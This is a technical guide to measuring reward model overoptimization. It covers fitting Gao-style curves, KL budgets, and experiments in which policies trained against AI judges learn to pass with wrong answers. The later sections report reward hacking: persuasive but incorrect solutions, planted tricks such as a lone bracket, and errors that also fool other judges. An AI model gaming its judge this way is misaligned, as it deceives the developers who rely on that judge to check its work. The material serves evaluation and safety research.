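Testers should save intermediate checkpoints on a schedule they fix in advance. They need frequent checkpoints at the start because Rafailov and colleagues found early peaks, and regular ones until the end because Liu and colleagues' runs changed late. For a run of 1,200 steps, testers could save the policy at steps 0, 12, 25, 50 and 100, and then every 100 steps. That gives 16 checkpoints, and grading 500 outputs from each takes 8,000 ground-truth judgments per run. If experts make those judgments, testers can grade a few checkpoints first and return to the others wherever quality seems to change.

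## Fitting and reading an overoptimization curve for a reward model

An overoptimization curve plots true quality against the optimization pressure on a policy. It shows how much a reward model can improve the policy, how much pressure gives the best result, and how quickly quality falls beyond that point. Gao and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and found simple formulas for the curve. Later researchers have applied these formulas to other training methods.

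### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues trained their small reward models on 90,000 comparisons labeled by the gold reward model and kept another 10,000 to test them. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human-written examples to follow instructions. They optimized it against each small reward model, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as optimization increased.

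Reward scores have no natural zero or unit, so the researchers shifted the scores to make the starting policy's average zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and from 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, with 0.55. The gold model also made mistakes, since it scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", the correct answer.

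### Formulas for the curve

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one, and let *R* be the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n follows

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b d*)

and reinforcement learning follows

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

Testers fit the constants *a* and *b* separately for each reward model and each method. With a larger *a*, quality rises faster at the start, and with a larger *b*, the reward model's errors reduce it sooner. The formulas use the square root of KL because KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy, so doubling the change quadruples the KL but only doubles *d*.

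The researchers found both formulas by trying several candidates and keeping those that fitted. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they chose it when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results well up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen whole runs when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right at the start of training, because its slope is infinite at *d* = 0. Replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*) removes that problem but gave worse extrapolations.

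The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the small reward model's score, which rises roughly in proportion to *d*. Testers can use the fitted curve to predict quality, but therefore have to measure the gap between the score and quality directly.

### Locating the peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*. Setting it to zero gives the distance at the peak,

*d*\* = *a*/(2*b*),

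and substituting this into the formula gives a height of *a*²/(4*b*). The gain is back to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*, which is twice the peak distance and four times the peak KL. Anyone working from the original paper should note that a caption there gives *a*/(2*b*) as the maximum score, although it is the distance.

Suppose a tester fits a best-of-n curve and gets *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25. The gain then changes as follows.

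| Distance *d* | KL (nats) | Outputs per prompt, *n* | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

For any *a* and *b*, stopping at a share *c* of the peak distance achieves *c*(2 − *c*) of the peak gain, so stopping at half the distance achieves 75% of it. In the example, the last quarter of the gain requires 25 times as many outputs. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little of the gain by stopping well before it.

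For reinforcement learning the slope is *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, so the peak is at

*d*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1).

At the peak distance *d*\*, *a* − *b* log *d*\* equals *b*, so the height of the peak is *b d*\*. Stopping at half the peak distance keeps about 85% of the gain. Going to twice the peak distance keeps 61%, whereas under best-of-n it would keep none.

The reinforcement learning peak is harder to predict, however, because *a*/*b* appears in an exponent. A 10% error in *a*/*b*, from 2 to 2.2, moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 11. The same error in the best-of-n example would move the peak only from 4 nats to 4.8.

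### Fitting a new curve

Dividing the gain by *d* turns both formulas into straight lines. Under best-of-n, *R*/*d* equals *a* − *bd*, and under reinforcement learning it equals *a* − *b* log *d*. Plotting *R*/*d* against *d* or log *d*, respectively, quickly shows whether the formula suits the data. To estimate *a* and *b*, testers should instead regress the gain on *d* and *d*² (or on *d* and *d* log *d*) without an intercept, because dividing by a small *d* magnifies the noise in the early measurements.

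Predicting the peak from measurements taken well before it is risky. In the example above, the true gains are 0.4375 at *d* = 0.5 and 0.75 at *d* = 1. If a tester has only these two points and measures the first as 0.42, the fitted peak moves from 4 nats to 6.7, and the recommended *n* from about 150 to about 2,150. Testers should keep increasing the pressure until quality has clearly fallen. If they cannot do that, they can refit the curve on random resamples of the prompts and report the range of peaks. When the range for *b* across resamples includes zero, the data do not show that there is a peak.

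Researchers should also record how they calculated KL. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) leaves its early KL curves out of its quantitative evidence because the researchers could no longer reconstruct all the processing applied to the horizontal-axis values.

The formulas assume a single hump, but real curves can have other shapes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four for best-of-n: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The paper argues that the curve never has more than one turning point. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) state this result more carefully in *Whether or Where?*. Suppose testers sort a policy's outputs by score and plot average quality against rank. The best-of-n curve cannot have more turning points than this plot, so it is guaranteed to have at most one only if the plot has at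 most one.

Gui and colleagues also checked how often declines occur, using public data on all 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 outputs per prompt. Only one combination showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in accuracy, which peaked at *n* = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by *n* = 32. Three other reward models made the results worse as soon as *n* exceeded one, by 8 to 17 points at *n* = 32. All four cases involved writing programs. Declines seem to be uncommon at this modest pressure, but the data cannot rule them out at *n* = 1,000, because an error confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until *n* approaches 1,000.

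### Reward model size, data and policy size

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same *a* for every size. With *a* fixed, a modest fall in *b* has a large effect. If *a* = 1, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

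More training data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a prediction error of 0.693 on the scale the researchers used. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave an error of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Repeating the same examples therefore helped far less than adding new ones. Larger reward models did not need much less data to cross the threshold, although the researchers warn that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other results.

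"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same. With only two sizes, this is weak evidence that a stronger policy doesn't exploit a reward model faster. It gives little guidance about a policy capable enough to work out what the reward model rewards.

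Rafailov and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods. The smallest policy began to lose quality almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to decline. These methods have no separate reward model. The policy itself learns which outputs people prefer, so a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model. The result therefore fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization pressure.

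In these experiments, Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold score with the share of comparisons that a policy's summaries won, as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for one formula over the other, and testers who need to extrapolate should compare both on measurements left out of the fit.

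### KL penalties

To keep the policy close to where it started, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. Lambert describes this as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the KL a policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, but on the same curve, so it had the same effect on quality as stopping an unpenalized run early. At a given KL, the small reward model scored penalized policies higher than unpenalized ones, but they were not measurably better.

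If this holds generally, testers can predict the effect of every penalty from one unpenalized run. The researchers caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far the policy moves in each update. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and the researchers could not explain why.

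Later work gives developers reasons to test the penalty they intend to use. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, policies trained with a KL penalty ended up much better than those trained without one. The penalty could have acted as early stopping, because an unpenalized policy moves further past the peak in the same run. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is harder to reconcile with a single curve. Its method periodically resets the penalty's reference policy to the current policy. This gave more gold reward at the same KL than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule, so gold reward can depend on the path a policy takes as well as how far it moves.

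A penalty on distance from the starting policy is also imprecise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that the outputs within a given KL of the starting policy are not the same as the outputs on which the reward model is reliable. A tight limit excludes some good outputs that the reward model would score correctly, and a loose one admits outputs that it would score incorrectly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that the penalty limits the damage but does not repair the reward model. The same paper notes that some recent large training runs use no KL penalty, but one of its examples had rewards based on fixed rules, so that example is weak evidence that training against a learned reward model can work without the penalty.

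### Why true quality falls

A reward model can be imperfect without causing a decline in quality. If it scores every output ten points too high, it still ranks them perfectly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes for errors of this kind. Whether quality declines depends on how the errors relate to quality among the highest-scoring outputs.

Independent, normally distributed noise makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but more selection still raises quality, so this noise cannot explain a decline in quality by itself. Gao and colleagues therefore link it to *a*, the initial slope, and attribute most of *b* to something else.

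One candidate is heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of quality and their tail is heavy enough compared with that of quality, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to where it started. This happens because extremely high scores then almost certainly come from extreme errors, and outputs with extreme errors are of average quality. Gui and colleagues worked out how the result depends on the error tails when quality has an upper limit. Average quality keeps rising towards the limit if errors are normal, levels off if their tails shrink exponentially, and rises before returning to its starting point if the tails are heavier.

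Heavy tails also make a KL limit ineffective. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*², so one output in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy could produce such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least about 10 points, its average quality would hardly change, and its KL would be only 0.08 nats. With still rarer and larger errors, it could get the same score at an even lower KL. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of one, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would require a KL of about 5,000 nats.

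Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models and mostly found none. The scores that the reward model Starling 7B gave to 16,000 outputs of a chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for sequences of words that Starling would overrate. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and an average score about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible outputs, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

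They suggest that quality declined in Gao and colleagues' experiment because the reward model's errors depended on output quality. The outputs that a reward model overrates most may have features that make them bad. In that case, even normally distributed errors can cause a decline. Gui and colleagues proved this for errors that vary more among bad outputs than among good ones. With enough selection, the top score almost always goes to a bad output with a large error, and the result is worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations of such errors, quality rose and then fell even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

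Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the turn comes when every answer is either right or wrong. The highest of *n* normally distributed scores lies roughly √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above their mean. Suppose that right answers score higher on average by Δ, but that the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is larger by *s*. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when *s*√(2 log *n*) equals Δ, which gives

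*n* ≈ exp(Δ²/(2*s*²)).

If Δ is 1, this happens at about 260 outputs when *s* is 0.3 and about 270,000 when *s* is 0.2. The formula is rough because it ignores how common right answers are, but it explains why two similar reward models can fail at very different values of *n*. The researchers used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Right answers generally scored higher on average, while the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

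A reward model's error can also depend on quality because the model makes errors on outputs unlike its training data, and Gao and colleagues think these errors were the main cause. If they are right, *b* falls with reward model size because larger models extrapolate better.

Rafailov and colleagues use a small example to show that DPO can have this problem even without a reward model to exploit. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons: A is preferred to B in one, and B to A in the other. To fit these data, a policy only has to make A and B equally likely. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B does this, but so does one that always answers C, which appears in neither comparison.

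Testers can use the shape of a best-of-n curve to partly distinguish these explanations. If the errors are independent of quality, a better output is always more likely to get a high score, so selection can't push average quality below the starting policy's. A curve that falls clearly below zero therefore shows that the errors depend on quality, but one that falls and stays above zero is compatible with either explanation.

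### Preference data and the KL budget

Developers who limit the KL divergence need to decide how much to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate this KL budget to the amount of preference data. If a reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the policy may move *K* nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log *M*, *K*}).

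In this argument, training is a choice among outputs whose quality is normally distributed. The best of *m* such outputs is about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above average. With a KL budget of *K* nats, the policy can choose from about *e*^*K* outputs, which limits the gain to √(2*K*) standard deviations. But *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different outputs, and the data contain no information about any others. Only a share *p* of these outputs is relevant to a given prompt, so the policy can use the data to choose from only about 2*pM* outputs, however large the KL budget is. This limits the gain to about √(2 log(2*pM*)) standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit.

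Testers can use the first limit to check their fits. If they measure quality in standard deviations among outputs to the same prompt, the gain cannot exceed about 1.41*d* in this model. A fitted *a* well above 1.41 in the best-of-n formula suggests that they miscalculated KL or that the distribution of quality is far from normal.

To test the effect of data, the researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They increased *M* from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs of outputs. For every reward model, they applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 outputs on 128 new prompts and recorded the peak average gold score. With the smallest reward model, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log *M* explained 99.0%, and √*M* explained 80%. Returns clearly diminish as data grow,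 but the first two fits are too close to choose between for this model. For the two larger models, √(log *M*) fitted somewhat better than log *M*.

Adding data therefore raises the gain by less and less. In the law's simplest form, with *p* = 1 and no limit on KL, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 22%.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in line with log(*pM*). A smaller budget would waste some of the data, and a larger one would risk overoptimization. Nobody knows *p* for a real dataset, so testers cannot calculate the budget from this rule alone, but they can use it to update a budget they have already measured. If best-of-n peaked at 4 nats with 10,000 comparisons, then with 100,000 comparisons testers could add log 10, or 2.3 nats, and try about 6.3 nats. This corresponds to choosing from about ten times as many outputs.

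This is a starting point for a new measurement. The experiment tested how the height of the peak changes with *M*, but the advice about its position comes from the theory. The theory also includes no decline after the peak, because it assumes that the reward model makes the best possible use of its data, so extra KL beyond the limit neither helps nor harms. The law describes how much a developer could gain, but testers still need a fitted curve to find out how much they would lose by using too much KL. They also need a separate curve for reinforcement learning, which uses much more KL for the same gain.

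Testers can fit the curve for the method they will use, take the low end of the plausible range for the peak, and set the budget at a quarter of that KL. Distance is the square root of KL, so this budget covers half the distance to that peak and keeps 75% of the peak gain under best-of-n and about 85% under reinforcement learning. Developers who can check quality often during training can go closer to the peak.

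### What synthetic labels leave out

All of these curves treat a model's judgment as the true quality. If the gold model shares some of the small reward model's errors, the curve will understate the decline and put the peak too high and too late. For example, if the curve above, with *b* = 0.25, came from a gold model and human judgments would have given *b* = 0.30, the real peak would be at 2.8 nats instead of 4, or about 43 outputs instead of 150. Stopping at the measured peak would still give a gain of 0.80, close to the real maximum of 0.83, because the curve is flat near its top. The error matters more further out, and at 9 nats the measured gain would be 0.75 while the real one would be 0.30.

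Synthetic labels are also more consistent than human ones. Gao and colleagues always labeled the output with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one. Aouad and colleagues repeated part of their study with about a third of the labels reversed at random, and the peak still grew roughly as √(log *M*). Random noise averages out over many comparisons, but a bias that most people share, such as a preference for confident answers, does not. A reward model trained on human labels would learn that bias, and a policy could exploit it. An experiment with synthetic labels leaves out this source of failure.

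A synthetic curve is therefore better for comparing reward models, or for learning how the peak moves with size and data, than for choosing exactly where to stop a real run. To check a stopping point, testers can have people compare outputs from the predicted peak with outputs from well beyond it. If people prefer the peak outputs 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

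## Training a policy against an AI judge to see how far it is fooled

When an AI judge accepts or rejects answers to questions that have an answer key, testers can count its mistakes and track how many wrong answers it accepts as training goes on.

### Measuring a judge's errors

The acceptance rate, the share of all answers that the judge accepts, has two parts. The judge accepts right answers at a rate of one minus its false negative rate, and wrong answers at its false positive rate. Altogether,

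acceptance = accuracy × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the formula for the judge-truth gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × false negative rate.

The false positive rate cannot exceed 1, and the last term can only reduce the gap, so the gap is at most 1 − accuracy.

At the start of Zhou's main experiment, the policy was right on 20.9% of problems, and the judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the right ones. The judge therefore accepted 71.6% of all answers, and the gap between that rate and the policy's accuracy was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. Almost all of the gap came from false positives, and it could still grow to 0.791 if the policy's accuracy stayed the same.

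Zhou also uses the limit as a forecast, by calculating it from the policy's accuracy before training. This forecast holds only if training doesn't make the policy less accurate. In one of Wang's experiments, accuracy started at 33%, so the forecast limit was 0.67. Accuracy then fell to 2% while acceptance reached 100%, so the gap was 0.98.

The gap can also be small when the judge is useless. If 20% of answers are right and a judge accepts a random 20%, the gap is about zero. The Matthews correlation avoids this problem. It is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, with both coded as 0 or 1, and it equals

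(true positive rate − false positive rate) × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (acceptance × (1 − acceptance))),

where the true positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a random one. In one of Zhou's runs it fell from 0.28 to about 0.09. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, count a fall in this correlation during training as reward hacking.

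Unlike these measures, the AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the score at which testers count an answer as accepted. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept before any training. To compare how much training changes them, Wang uses the fooled fraction,

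(false positive rate now − false positive rate at the start) / (1 − false positive rate at the start).

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge's false positive rate has not changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. If the false positive rate rises from 27% to 86%, the fooled fraction is about 0.81.

### One model as policy and judge

In each round of Zhou's self-play experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, then graded its own answers without seeing the reference answers. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same problem and used DPO to make the accepted ones more likely.

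Two rounds of training against the judge raised the policy's pass rate on 1,319 held-out problems from 72% to 94%, with no gain in accuracy. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was then 0.735, more than nine tenths of the largest possible. Three more rounds left the pass rate and the gap roughly unchanged.

Because the model was grading itself, the rise could have come from the judge becoming more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the untrained model grade wrong answers to 128 problems from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. In the same test, the share accepted rose from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The accepted wrong answers from after training were clearly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes, and they were shorter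 on average than those from before.

In this comparison, when Zhou used the judge's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 percentage points and accuracy stayed flat. In the control run, which rewarded matches with the reference answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. The control shows that the training method did not cause the gap to widen when the judge's verdict was the reward.

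However, all these runs suppressed the model's written reasoning. With reasoning enabled, the policy started at 84% accuracy on varied versions of the school problems, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the policy started at 89% accuracy, and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

In the run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, so these small gaps don't mean it had become good at catching errors. The gap was small because few answers were wrong, and it would grow if the same policy moved on to harder problems. Testers should therefore report the false positive rate next to the gap.

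Accuracy can also be low without any suppression. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with its reasoning enabled, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, and picked the programs that the same model judged best. Going from one program to the best of 16 widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap also depended heavily on the judge's prompt. For a Llama judge scoring the same programs, the best-of-16 gap was −0.11 with a strict prompt and 0.72 with a lenient one, so testers should use the exact prompt that the developers will use in training.

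The failure doesn't occur in every run. Zhou repeated self-play five times with Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, changing only the random seed. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Whether the errors fool other judges

If a policy learned only one judge's quirks, developers could catch the errors with another judge. Zhou had four other models grade the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from before and after self-play. The last column applies Wang's fooled fraction to Zhou's figures.

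| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |

All four judges accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although none had provided rewards. Even a panel that required the Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma judges to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

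The size of the effect varies widely. The Llama judge's false positive rate rose by only 9 points, but the share of right answers it accepted also fell, from 75% before training to 65% after, so its verdicts still lost most of their value.

Wang found weaker transfer in a similar check with a smaller Llama judge. Wrong answers that had fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly affected it, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for two policies. Answers that had fooled larger Qwen judges gave fractions between 0.07 and 0.36. Errors that fool a weak judge may be too obvious to fool another model, whereas a policy trained against a better judge has to find errors that are harder to notice. A second judge from another family can therefore detect some of the cases where the first was fooled, but its approval is poor evidence that the first judge was not fooled.

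### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang kept the policy and the judge separate and did not update the judge during training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems after brief training on worked solutions. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and were not given the reference answers. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

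Wang trained 12 pairs, with two to four runs each, and recorded when and how far each policy fooled its judge. The onset is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches a threshold (0.3 in the table below) and stays there for two consecutive measurements. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Onset (steps) | Plateau | Accuracy, step 0 to 150 | Acceptance, step 0 to 150 |
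|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% |
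| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 33% to 11% | 60% to 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 61% to 44% | 65% to 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% to 30% | 60% to 88% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 33% to 2% | 62% to 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% to 21% | 59% to 94% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 61% to 47% | not logged |

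Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang logged it. No pair's accuracy, averaged over its runs, rose by more than 4 percentage points at any check. With 200 test problems, chance moves a single measurement by about 3.4 points, and Wang took the best of 20 to 25 checks, so even the largest gain could be luck. Chance could also have hidden a real gain of a few points.

To see what this training recipe could achieve with a perfect signal, Wang rewarded correct answers instead, in two runs per policy, and tested the results on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress against the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), but the judges did cause its sharp declines. It still scored 32% after 150 steps when rewarded for correct answers, but fell to 9% and 2% when trained against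 the weakest judges.

The wrong answers that fooled the judges looked like ordinary student work. Of the 220 that Wang classified, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a number or a relation. None contained strange symbols or messages to the judge.

Reading the solutions also exposed errors in the ground truth. When a solution didn't mark its answer, Wang's program took the last number, so it misread solutions that ended with a remark such as "240 oysters in 2 hours". In the pair with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy, 12 of 50 answers counted as wrong were right. Correcting for this lowers that pair's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37.

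### What sets the pace

Some judges took three or four times as long to fool as others. One explanation is the judge's own quality. Another is the gap in capability between judge and policy, and Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Both explanations predict that a better judge will last longer. Only the second predicts that a more capable policy will fool the same judge sooner.

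Wang tested whether a judge takes longer to fool when the gap between its performance and the policy's is larger, using judge-policy pairs chosen before training against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The gap was calculated as log(AUC/(1 − AUC)) for the judge minus the same expression for the policy's accuracy. It was larger between the 3-billion-parameter judge and the small policy (2.40) than between the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy (1.49). Yet the 3-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. A second comparison, between the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter judges, had the same result, with 19 steps against 37.

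Wang's results for the four judges paired with both policies also give little support to the gap explanation. With three of these judges, the larger policy took longer than the smaller one to reach the onset in the table, and with the fourth it took about as long, although not all of these differences are statistically clear. This may be because the larger policy is right more often, so more of its groups of eight answers contain a right one that the judge can score above the persuasive wrong ones.

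Across all 12 pairs, the plateau tended to be lower where the judge's AUC was higher (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The plateau's correlation with the capability gap was only −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. The onset was not clearly correlated with either the AUC or the capability gap.

The 12 judge-policy pairs can't settle the question because they include only two policies. For a given policy, the gap is the judge's AUC on a different scale minus a constant, so both measures rank that policy's judges in the same order. The rankings can differ only across the two policies, which may differ in other ways. The pairs also share judges and policies, which makes the intervals too narrow, yet the interval for the difference between the two correlations still reaches zero for both the onset and the plateau. AUC is also an imperfect measure of a judge's quality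 because it depends on whose answers the judge is grading. Every judge that Wang tested with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers.

The experiment also barely covers judges that are much less capable than their policies, which is the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and the two were about equally capable, with the judge solving 58.5% of the problems and the policy 61%. That judge resisted being fooled for about as long as a 1.5-billion-parameter judge paired with the same policy, so the result gives no evidence that a capability gap affects how long a judge resists.

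Other studies mostly compare judges while keeping the policy fixed, so they can't show whether a judge is harder to fool because of its own ability or because of its lead over the policy. In *RLSR* (2025), policies quickly learned to mislead small judges with deceptive formatting and calculations, while OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted. Either explanation fits this result, because a better judge is also further ahead of the policy.

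*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* did vary the policy's size, on creative writing tasks. It used a larger model's preferences as the ground truth for quality. Against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, quality peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded runs, which lasted about 460 steps. The gap explanation predicts this order. But when the judge gave its verdict immediately, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450. If the gap matters, its effect seems to depend on the kind of judge.

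A judge can improve on a fixed test set and still become easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compare mathematical answers with a reference. On a set of difficult cases, it recognized 62% of right answers, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were also more often right. But when the fine-tuned model served as the training reward, the policy learned to exploit it, and even the best version of that policy averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original model as the judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned before their verdicts were more accurate on a fixed set, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher peak quality in seven of eight comparisons. Wang's correlation with AUC comes from general-purpose models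 not specially trained as judges, and it may not hold for fine-tuned ones.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) offer an explanation that involves both models and doesn't rely on a capability gap. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge accepts it, so the rate at which it is rewarded for the trick is proportional to the probability of producing it multiplied by the probability of the judge accepting it. The researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter policy 14 known tricks in varying amounts, such as answering with a lone bracket, and trained it against seven judges that had the reference answer. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy came to exploit a trick, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest product. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. Doubling the product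 roughly halved the time before the policy began exploiting the trick.

Exploitation also occurred only on problems that the starting policy rarely solved. When most answers in a group fail, an accepted trick stands out, so training reinforces it more strongly, about 2.6 times as much in this experiment. This fits Zhou's finding that the danger is greatest where accuracy is low. However, Lyu and colleagues planted the tricks themselves, and it is harder to list in advance all the ways a policy might get a word problem wrong.

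The evidence so far suggests that judge quality matters more than the capability gap when the judge is at least as capable as the policy. It does not settle what happens when the judge is much weaker, as it will be if developers use older models to supervise newer ones.

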